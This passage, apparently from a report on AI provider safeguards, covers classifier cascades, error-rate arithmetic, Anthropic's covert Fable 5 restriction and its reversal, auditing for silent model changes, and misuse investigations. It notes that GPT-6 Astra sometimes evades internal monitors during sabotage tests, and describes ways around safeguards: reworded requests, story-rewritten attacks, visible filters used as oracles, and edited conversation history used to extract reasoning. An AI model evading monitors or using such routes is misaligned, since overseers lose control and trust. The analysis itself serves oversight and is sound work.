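Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the first generation to the final system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues also give a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own later version of the first-generation design, and the final system's rate is only about a third lower than that. The cascade without a probe had a refusal rate of 0.036%. The final system's clearest gain is that it uses about an eighth of that cascade's compute.

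### OpenAI's and Google's monitors

OpenAI's two-stage monitor is also a cascade, but its fast first stage flags text by topic, while Anthropic's flags signs of harm. A student's question about influenza should therefore go to OpenAI's slower model, whereas Anthropic's probe should let it through. OpenAI's approach sends more harmless text to the slower model, but the first stage doesn't have to detect bad intent.

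OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra describes the same design. The topic stage combines probes with an updated text classifier, and the slower model, a "safety reasoner", assigns each answer to a category in a list of threats. OpenAI also uses this system to block some work with both good and harmful uses that the model isn't trained to refuse, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or, for users outside the trusted access programme, searching for software flaws at scale. For higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers that can pause an answer run alongside this system and also pass worrying conversations to the safety reasoner.

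The July figures for GPT-5.6 suggest how much OpenAI gains by checking both the prompt and the answer. The monitor's recall for biology and cybersecurity was 87.7% and 74.9% on prompts, 89.7% and 79.8% on answers, and 94.8% and 80.6% overall. If all these figures refer to the same cases, and misses on prompts and answers were independent, overall recall would be about 98.7% and 94.9%. The actual cybersecurity figure is far lower, and less than one point above the figure for answers alone. The monitor seems to miss both the prompt and the answer in the same difficult exchanges. OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers to make them less likely to fail together, but these figures cover only the monitor and can't show whether that works.

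*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes built to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A cascade with two thresholds accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. The researchers write that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

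Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole text missed about 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the harmless computer code around them lowered the average. The researchers selected a probe that uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, and it missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts. A company's results on short questions are therefore little evidence of how well its filter handles entire codebases.

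Kramár and colleagues also disclose how they weighted errors when setting the threshold. A false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A false positive on a harmless security question counted much less, so people who work in security should expect more wrong flags than other users. In the tests, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. It missed 42% of a set of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The researchers say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. The filter in the Gemini product may do better or worse than these research results.

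Google's documents are much less specific. Its *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) lists safety filters and "conditional system instructions" among the protections outside its models. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the company has recently strengthened its frontier safety mitigations, but doesn't specify the layer, the scope or any numbers. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a newer card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026, which is the better starting point for checking Google's current filters.

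### Where Claude Fable 5 draws the line

Readers need to know what a company wants to block before they can interpret an error rate. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories and calls two of them "dual use" because the same work can help attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
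| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking apart malware to study it, security courses | Allow |

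Anthropic says defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, but that it prohibits them because they help attackers far more. If other widely available models become able to find a certain kind of software flaw, Anthropic's rule would move a request to find it from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. A test result from the summer could therefore be out of date even if nobody has edited the rules.

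Most of the low-risk category falls within what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that a provider blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. A classifier gives each request a score, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so a request now gets through only if it looks very clearly safe.

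An outsider who sees a wrong block should consider the threshold as well as the classifier. If a programmer's debugging request gets blocked, the classifier may have mistaken it for hacking. It may also have scored the request as probably harmless, and Anthropic may have set the threshold low enough to block it anyway. In that case, the remedy could be a different threshold instead of a better classifier.

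*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with nearly all biology queries blocked. The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone trying to build a weapon. Intent is also hard to judge in biology. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic could have held back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter, but it chose to release the model and send biology questions to a less capable one.

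To reduce the false positives, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Raising the threshold would also have reduced them, but it would have let more harmful requests through. In August Anthropic announced that the new version had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Users should now see far fewer of them when they ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology. At the time of the update, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

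The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter interrupts people, not how many harmful requests the new version misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but that wording doesn't give a number, and this is the part of the claim that most needs one.

### Why one flag proves little

A filter can look almost perfect in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in use. Anthropic encountered part of this problem with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic based the classifier on a list of warning signs that the agency could share outside classified settings. The agency couldn't share secrets and Anthropic had to protect users' conversations,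 so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Together, those three figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. The test also included few harmless prompts. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless, and a filter with an actual false positive rate of almost 4% could still wrongly flag none of them.

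Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A later step that summarises several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful test prompts that Anthropic's own red-teamers sent without knowing it was running.

The rarity of harmful requests makes false alarms a problem even for a very accurate filter. Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

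- True flags: 95% of 100, which is 95.
- False flags: 0.05% of 99,999,900, which is about 50,000.
- Chance that a flagged exchange is harmful: 95 out of about 50,095, or roughly 0.2%.

The filter flags about 526 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. This ratio is based on an assumed 100 harmful exchanges and depends heavily on that number. If there were 10,000, about 16% of the flags would be correct. A provider can't work out the true number of harmful exchanges from its count of flags, because the count includes mistaken flags and leaves out the harmful exchanges the filter missed.

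A filter can be accurate enough for interrupting answers but not for banning users. Interrupting 50,000 answers out of 100 million is a minor nuisance, especially if the user gets an answer from another model, but banning 50,000 people would be indefensible if nearly all of them had done nothing wrong. A further check helps, but most of the remaining cases could still be false. If a reviewer caught 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 true cases and 500 false ones would remain.

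Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but only if the filter's mistakes are unrelated. If they are, and the false positive rate is 0.05%, an honest person who sends 1,000 messages has about a 39% chance of at least one flag. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster on certain accounts. A toxicologist who asks similar questions every day may collect dozens of flags.

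### What harmless test prompts can show

An outsider can test part of a filter by sending harmless prompts on subjects close to the forbidden ones. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 is a good starting point because it includes uses that the classifiers should not block. If a request to explain a historical software flaw triggers a cyber classifier, that is probably a false positive by the company's own definition. A blocked request to scan a public system is weaker evidence of an error, since Anthropic says it blocks a large fraction of these requests.

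Testers should write the prompts and decide what counts as a block before they start. They should send each prompt in a new conversation, through an interface that reports classifier blocks separately from the model's own refusals. They should also include some prompts on subjects unrelated to security. OpenAI warns in its post on the release of Astra that its checks may interrupt work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity, and a test made up only of security questions would miss such cases. The order should be random, because a run of borderline questions may affect how the provider treats the account. A tester could then repeat the same set every month to look for changes, or on another cloud service to look for differences.

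Such a test can confirm that a visible filter exists, show roughly which subjects trigger it, and estimate the false positive rate for the kind of prompt tested. If the filter blocks 10 of 200 harmless security questions, the rate for similar questions is probably between about 2.5% and 9%. That could still be consistent with a published rate of 0.05% across all traffic, because most traffic has nothing to do with security. Checking the 0.05% figure would require a large, representative sample of real traffic, which outsiders don't have. At that rate, a tester would need about 6,000 ordinary prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one block.

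Harmless prompts can't measure false negatives, because a filter that blocks textbook virology may still miss a well-disguised request for help with a weapon. They also can't show how well the filter resists someone who keeps trying. If a prompt gets a normal answer, the filter may have scored it as safe, or a probe may have flagged it and a stronger classifier cleared it. In Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system ultimately flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges that got a closer look would have ended with an ordinary answer. There may also have been no filter running on that conversation, as with most of Claude's traffic if the "percentage" in the nuclear trial was small.

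## Silent changes to the answer

When a provider flags a request, it can change the system's answer instead of blocking the request, so that the user gets something weaker, more cautious or just different. Someone who doesn't know the answer was changed may rely on it rather than look for help elsewhere, as they would know to do after a refusal.

### Ways to change an answer without refusing

The simplest way to change an answer silently is to add text to the prompt. Anthropic's extra instructions for likely spam and OpenAI's safety summaries both work like this. An added instruction could tell the model to keep to general points or leave out code, and the user would see an ordinary, rather vague reply. This method takes few resources, but because the model reads the added text, a persistent user can sometimes get the model to repeat it.

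The provider can also pass the request to another model. This is usually the easiest change to detect from outside, because the other model differs in style and general knowledge as well as in the quality of its answers.

Steering vectors change a model's internal activations, the numbers that a probe reads. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to some trait. They might average the activations over careful answers and over careless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, v. While the model is writing, the provider adds a multiple of v to the activations: a′ = a + αv, where a is the original activations and α is the strength. A small α nudges the answer towards the trait, but a large one tends to produce nonsense.

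Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) changes a model's behavior by training a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In a common version, the provider replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The provider can train this small addition for a specific purpose, such as giving worse advice on one subject, then keep it in memory and apply it only to flagged requests.

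### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic described new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and said it would tell users whenever one caused a fallback. The post didn't mention the restriction on frontier AI development. Anthropic described that restriction in the system card, where it wrote that Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier AI development but that safeguards would limit its effectiveness, and that these "will not be visible to the user".

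The card listed prompt modification, steering vectors and PEFT only as examples, so readers couldn't tell which of them Anthropic was using. In the revised card, Anthropic describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which fits steering vectors or PEFT a little better than prompt modification. Anthropic also discloses, in a section on the model's welfare, that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress, while the launched version caused no increase in those signs. Users might therefore have noticed a crude intervention from the model's reasoning, but the version they received probably lacked the most obvious effect.

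In the original passage, which Willison copied before the revision, Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The revised card omits both figures. Together they imply that the effect on some customers could be large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%.

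Criticism began within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as cover for monopoly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* also quotes him calling it "shockingly hostile". Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology.

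Within two days, Anthropic apologised and did roughly that. Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice each time. The company warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

Some objections were to the restriction itself rather than its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Goldman reports this as a worry about the balance of power. The reversal didn't address this complaint because the restriction stayed. Willison welcomed the notices but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category.

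### Why a company might want secrecy

Anthropic's explanation, which Willison also reproduced, was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough to release takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which the company said allowed it to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Mowshowitz points out that a visible switch of models gives everyone an "oracle", because they learn after each attempt whether the classifier has fired. A provider that expects this needs a larger safety margin, which blocks more harmless work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also said that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless.

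Later evidence makes secrecy seem less necessary. Anthropic's explanation fits its visible biology filter, which the company took until August to narrow, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. But by September 2026, three months after the reversal, Anthropic's developer documentation listed frontier AI development among the categories in which the company measures low volumes of false positives. The restriction was then visible and, by the company's own account, fairly precise. This suggests that secrecy mainly saved Anthropic some time, but it doesn't refute the original argument, because Anthropic gives no number and the filter may have become easier to evade.

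According to the same documentation, Anthropic also discourages probing by billing developers for refusals in a few categories, including this one, even if the model has produced no output. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused prompt of 412 tokens costs about 0.4 cents, and 10,000 such prompts would cost about $41. That wouldn't trouble anyone who can afford to train a frontier model. Refusals also count towards limits on the number of requests, which probably matter more.

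### What secrecy costs everyone else

The clearest damage is to research. If someone had used Fable 5 in June to compare how well models build training systems, they would have measured the effect of the restriction and reported it as the model's ability. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that scientists may also end up with invalid findings when a provider covertly serves a different model from the one advertised.

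A test in the Fable 5 card suggests how hard a silent change would be to notice. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks carried out by typing commands, Anthropic reports 88% for Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, and 84.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic also recorded that Fable 5 fell back to another model, Opus 4.8, in 20.9% of its trials, which probably explains the lower score. Without that record, readers would see only a gap of 3.7 points. Assuming 445 independent trials of each model, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time if the two were equally good, so most researchers would not have concluded that anything was wrong.

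Users also come to suspect many answers that the safeguard never touched. Mowshowitz argues that if the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests but people worry about 3% of them, the worry does more harm than a visible fallback on 0.3% would. Any odd answer about machine learning could be sabotage, and the provider can't easily prove that it isn't. Lambert, one user who lost trust, credited Anthropic with a quick reversal but wrote in Interconnects that it did not fully repair that trust.

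The broadest objection is that a company could use the same tools for other purposes. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research group Forethought, describes how a model trained to be honest or impartial could become less so whenever a classifier detects a certain subject. The change could apply to one political party or even one person, and the company could remove it the next day. Governments might also press companies to use such tools, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. Forethought offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but argues that the Fable 5 case proves it is feasible and came to light only because Anthropic disclosed it.

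Mowshowitz's partial answer is that every AI company already inhibits some answers invisibly through training, so the dispute is over how much is acceptable. That is true, but an intervention that depends on a classifier is harder for outsiders to check, because it may affect one customer and not show up in anyone else's tests. Limits that come from training are in the model for everyone, so researchers anywhere can look for them and compare findings.

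### What users and developers can see now

The restriction now works like Fable 5's other visible safeguards. Anthropic's apps show a notice, and the API returns the refusal category "frontier_llm". A developer who sets up automatic fallback can either list up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose the substitute.

Developers can still miss a switch by reading the wrong field. When an answer arrives in pieces, the opening message contains the name of the model the developer requested. If a classifier intervenes partway through, another model finishes the answer, and a program that saved only the opening message would record the wrong name. Later turns may go straight to the substitute without the usual marker, as explained in the first chapter. Anthropic tells developers to identify those turns from the usage record, which has an entry for the substitute model but none for the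 requested one.

The UK AI Security Institute has built these checks into Inspect, its software for testing models. Inspect can record which model produced each answer and count the fallbacks in each test. *Fallbacks*, a page of Inspect's documentation, also warns that a refusal without a fallback typically scores zero, which makes it look exactly like a genuine failure at the task. A visible safeguard can therefore also distort a result if nobody reads the notice.

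### Switching and stricter settings at OpenAI

In 2025, OpenAI began switching models in sensitive conversations to protect users. It sent messages that showed signs of distress or dealt with emotional subjects to models it considered better at handling them. After users noticed the unannounced change, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

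That is a weak form of notice because users have to suspect a switch before they can ask about it. Each message can also go to a different model, so the one that answers their question may not be the one that wrote the earlier reply. People who had chosen a particular model for its manner had reason to object even if the substitute gave better advice. A small label on each answer would have dealt with both problems, and it probably would not have helped attackers.

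GPT-6 Astra has a stricter setting for higher-risk accounts, which lets OpenAI change how the same model treats different people. (The chapter on account monitoring covers how users are flagged.) According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained this ability into the model. Because no second model has to take over, a flagged user could get a refusal in Astra's usual style to a prompt that it would answer for a colleague.

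The user can see the refusal, but not that it depends on the account. This dependence also limits what published error rates can show. OpenAI reports a low rate of needless refusals for benign biology prompts, which may be accurate for ordinary accounts but far too low for a flagged one. The overview doesn't give separate figures for the stricter setting.

### Testing with metadata

The easiest test is to save all the metadata returned with each answer, including the model name, the reason the model stopped, the token counts, any fallback marker and the request ID. This reveals a switch to another model if the provider reports it honestly. It would not have revealed the June restriction, because Fable 5 did produce those answers.

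| Change | In honest metadata? | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Perhaps, as extra input tokens, if the provider counts them | The model repeats the added text |
| Another model | Yes, in the model name | Different style and knowledge on every subject |
| Steering vector | No | Worse results on the flagged subject; broken reasoning if the steering is too strong |
| Small set of extra weights | Not unless the altered version has its own name | Worse results on the flagged subject |
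| Stricter refusals for one account | No | The same prompts succeed from another account |

For most of these changes, the tester has to study the answers themselves.

### Comparing the answers

Researchers have developed good methods for a related problem, in which a provider sells access to one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) sets out a basic approach. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. One version measures the similarity of two texts by counting the positions where they have the same character or token. If S(A, B) is the average similarity between an answer from A and an answer from B, the test statistic is S(trusted, trusted) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(trusted, API). It is close to zero if the two sources are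 the same, and grows as answers within a source become more alike than answers across sources.

Zhu and colleagues use fewer requests to the API and more computing on the tester's side. According to *DiFR* (2025), their method takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then ranks the API's answer among the local ones by the probabilities the local model assigns. If both are the same model, the API's answer should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If it keeps landing near one end, the API's model differs in some way from the local copy.

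Both methods can raise a false alarm about an honest provider, because two companies may serve the same model with different randomness settings, default instructions or repetition penalties, all of which change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for randomness and looks for a minority of answers that are unusually improbable for the advertised model. A provider that substitutes another model on some requests produces such a minority, while honest differences in settings shift the whole batch of answers together. The researchers tested the method on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services running two open models. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges.

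That price puts such audits within anyone's reach, but they don't transfer easily to Claude or ChatGPT. All three methods compare the API with a copy of the model that the tester trusts, and nobody outside Anthropic has a trusted copy of Fable 5. A tester could compare this month's answers with last month's, or one cloud service with another, but a difference would then show only that something had changed. A dishonest provider could also mix in the substitute at random or recognise test prompts and serve the right model for those, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* warns. (The chapter on technical proof covers cryptographic ways of showing which model answered.)

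The choice of prompts matters even more, because a safeguard acts only on certain subjects, while a provider that wants to save money may substitute a model on any request. If a safeguard affected 0.03% of ordinary prompts, an audit of 200 such prompts would have about a 6% chance of including at least one affected answer.

### How many requests it takes

Suppose a tester suspects that a silent restriction has reduced the success rate on AI engineering tasks from 70% to 60%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The usual formula for the number of tasks in each group is:

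n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more careful formula gives 356, so the tester needs about 355 tasks per group, or 710 altogether. Detecting a fall from 70% to 40% would take only about 40 tasks per group, while detecting one from 70% to 65% would take nearly 1,400. A company that weakened its answers only slightly would therefore be very hard to catch, though it would also slow its competitors less.

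All of this assumes the tester knows which tasks to try. A change that affects 0.03% of traffic would appear about three times in 10,000 ordinary requests, with a 5% chance of not appearing at all. The affected answers would look like the slightly poor answers that every model produces. If the restriction cut success by ten points on those requests, the overall success rate would fall by 0.003 of a percentage point, and detecting that would take more than three billion requests per group. Someone working at an affected organisation would have a far better chance of noticing the change if they already suspected something.

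These numbers also show why secrecy works against attackers. They can tell from one request whether a filter with a visible fallback has fired, but they need hundreds of tasks to detect a silent drop from 70% to 60%, just as an honest researcher does. A company can't make the change this hard for attackers to detect without making it equally hard for researchers.

A careful tester would therefore write matched pairs of tasks. For example, the same distributed computing problem could appear once as part of training a language model and once as part of a weather simulation. Experts would first have to judge the two versions to be equally hard. The tester would then send the versions in random order, so that a service slowdown or software update affects both equally, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which version they came from. To look for a per-account setting, the tester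 would instead send identical tasks from different accounts, if the account owners and the provider's rules allow it.

Even a convincing difference wouldn't show what caused it. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse, and Goldman attributes this to changes the company had quietly rolled out. Outsiders could hardly have told such changes from a deliberate restriction by measurement alone.

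### A published "system spec"

Outsiders are unlikely to detect a narrow silent change, so Forethought proposes that companies make commitments in advance. Several companies publish a model spec, which describes how they want their model to behave. Anthropic's is called Claude's constitution and is separate from the rules it uses to train classifiers. Under it, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is failing to do so. In June, Anthropic trained the model towards that standard and then ran a system around it that did the opposite.

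A system spec would apply to everything between the user's prompt and the answer, including filters and any changes to the model while it runs. A company could write a new document or declare that its existing one covers the whole system. Forethought also wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions. An employee who discovered such an intervention would then have a clear breach to report.

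Such a pledge would need careful wording, because a ban on "undisclosed" interventions would have allowed the Fable 5 restriction, which Anthropic had disclosed. Forethought partly anticipates this by asking for a standard of prominence, which would stop a company from putting the disclosure in an obscure section of a long card. Extending the constitution to the whole system would have been stricter, because the silent restriction plainly conflicted with the constitution.

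Deciding which adjustments a spec should list is harder. Providers constantly adjust answers, for example by adding the date, searching the web, inserting a note about a user's earlier crisis, or choosing a faster model for an easy question. A spec that listed every adjustment would be unreadable, but if it listed only "safety" measures, the company would decide what counts as one. A better rule might be to list any adjustment made without telling the user that can make the answer less useful to them or steer its content for someone else's benefit. The list would then include OpenAI's stricter setting for flagged users but not the addition of the date.

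Forethought itself calls the protection from such pledges "rather weak" and expects that outside verification will have to follow. A company willing to mislead its users could also publish a misleading spec. But with a published spec, someone at a basically honest company would have to ask before launch whether a planned safeguard breaks a public promise, and it seems quite likely that this question would have stopped the June restriction. The company would also give up little secrecy. An entry for Fable 5 would have needed the subject, the fact that answers got worse without notice, and the estimated share of traffic, all of which Anthropic had already published in the card.

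## Account monitoring and abuse investigations

Filters and silent changes act on one exchange at a time, so offline monitoring has to catch misuse in which each exchange looks ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio based in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception.

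### From stored text to a decision about an account

To compare exchanges, a provider has to keep them for a while. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through. The attack is plain when the provider sees the variations together, though any one of them might pass for an odd request.

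Automated systems search the stored text first. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Anthropic has a method, described in the first chapter, that summarises conversations and then analyses the summaries together, which makes it practical to look for patterns in far more text than people could read. But summaries lose detail. A summary of one chat from the dating apps would probably have mentioned flirting and little else, so an investigator would have needed other clues, such as thousands of accounts sharing the same instructions.

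Investigators also try to link related accounts. In one case, Anthropic investigated an account that was used to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It traced the operators' logins to proxies (servers that hide where traffic comes from) that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic suggests that legitimate businesses use the same kind of end-user ID that OpenAI offers, scrambled to protect the user's privacy.

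People review some of what the software flags. OpenAI's reviewers can find a violation, pass the case on for closer review, or dismiss it. If an offence warrants a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately and tries to stop the person from opening new accounts. For text from its strongest models, Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read flagged conversations, and it records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter. Outsiders can't see that log, but eligible business customers can get audit records of access to their own data, so access logging is one of the few claims about human review that anyone outside the company can check.

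OpenAI says it monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in external products. However, the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

### One investigation, from a tip to a ban

The September threat report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. GTG-04001 is the report's code for a Russian-speaking person in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. According to Anthropic, this person used Claude to run the daily output of a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, in coordination with Russian state media.

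Anthropic learned of the network through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The project's reporting helped Anthropic start an internal review. Most of the account activity that reviewers sampled favoured Wagner and the country's government, or attacked France and the opposition. Much of the text looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, and the user had told Claude to remove habits of style that might identify it as machine-written.

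Other work on the account was harder to explain as journalism. The user had Claude write staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the president and to Russia, and score employees' articles for their politics. When Claude objected to the political scoring, the user gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, since naming them could have led security forces to act against them. The user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic says the tip started the review, not these refusals. Counting refusals on each account might have flagged this one earlier, but it would also have flagged the accounts of many novelists.

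The investigators linked the user to Politology, an influence organisation that they believe came under the control of Russian foreign intelligence in late 2023. They removed the account and the organisation behind it, and built automated detections based on how the operation had behaved. Adding these detections to the filters may be the investigation's most lasting result, because they should flag another operator who behaves the same way, even without a tip.

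An outsider can check part of this story. The station exists, its broadcasts were public, and All Eyes on Wagner had published its own findings about the station's funding. But Anthropic holds the prompts, the account and the evidence for the link to Russian intelligence.

Another case in the report began when Anthropic's internal detections found an account running about a thousand fake social media accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. A biology case began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Reviewers investigated further because they were concerned about the military institute named in the application. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. A person whose account is banned may have several others.

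OpenAI's recent cases are similar. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and judged that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers earlier bans, including those of romance scammers and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. In all of these reports, the company supplies most of the evidence.

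### Why the cases don't show what the monitoring misses

Anthropic could hardly have described the staff contracts in Bangui without reading the account's conversations, so someone is clearly reviewing at least some accounts. The twenty published cases don't show how much misuse the reviewers miss, because they are as consistent with 25 operations in total as with 2,000. Anthropic also writes that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't a fair sample even of the misuse it caught.

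The operators who get caught may be the careless ones. One French-speaking criminal in the report left a server address and passwords exposed. A more careful operator is less likely to appear in a threat report and is probably more dangerous.

The cases do contain some evidence about delay. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. A group of about 70 fake news websites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025, but Anthropic's report covers only operations that it stopped from December onwards, so the pattern was public for at least eleven weeks before the ban. Anthropic still describes this as an early disruption, because the network had not yet built a real audience. If companies regularly published the time from an operation's first prompt to its ban, along with the share of cases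 that began with an outside tip, readers could at least see whether detection was getting faster. They would still know nothing about the cases that nobody found. (The chapter on missed traffic covers ways of estimating those.)

### Catching attempts to copy a model

Copying a model through its answers, or distillation, is a natural target for offline monitoring because it takes an enormous number of exchanges. Anthropic describes covert campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies. It gives a scale for five of them:

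| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

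The other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, got exchanges through resellers. SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded, and MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through 3,500 accounts, an average of more than 850 per account. A simple limit per account could catch that. Moonshot's traffic would have been much harder to notice. In one ten-day period, it passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. If it spread them evenly over the 5,380 accounts, each account sent fewer than six a day, less than many ordinary users send.

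Anthropic checks account metadata for signs that accounts belong to the same proxy network, then tries to trace the network to an organisation so that it can act against all the accounts together. It also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract the model's abilities. When the company is confident that requests are part of a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Suspicious accounts may also have to pass an identity check.

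Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful for copying. Much of their value lies in the reasoning the model does before it answers, so Claude now gives only a summary of that reasoning. Attackers had made Claude reveal its reasoning by editing the earlier parts of the conversation that led to it, so with Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from making such edits.

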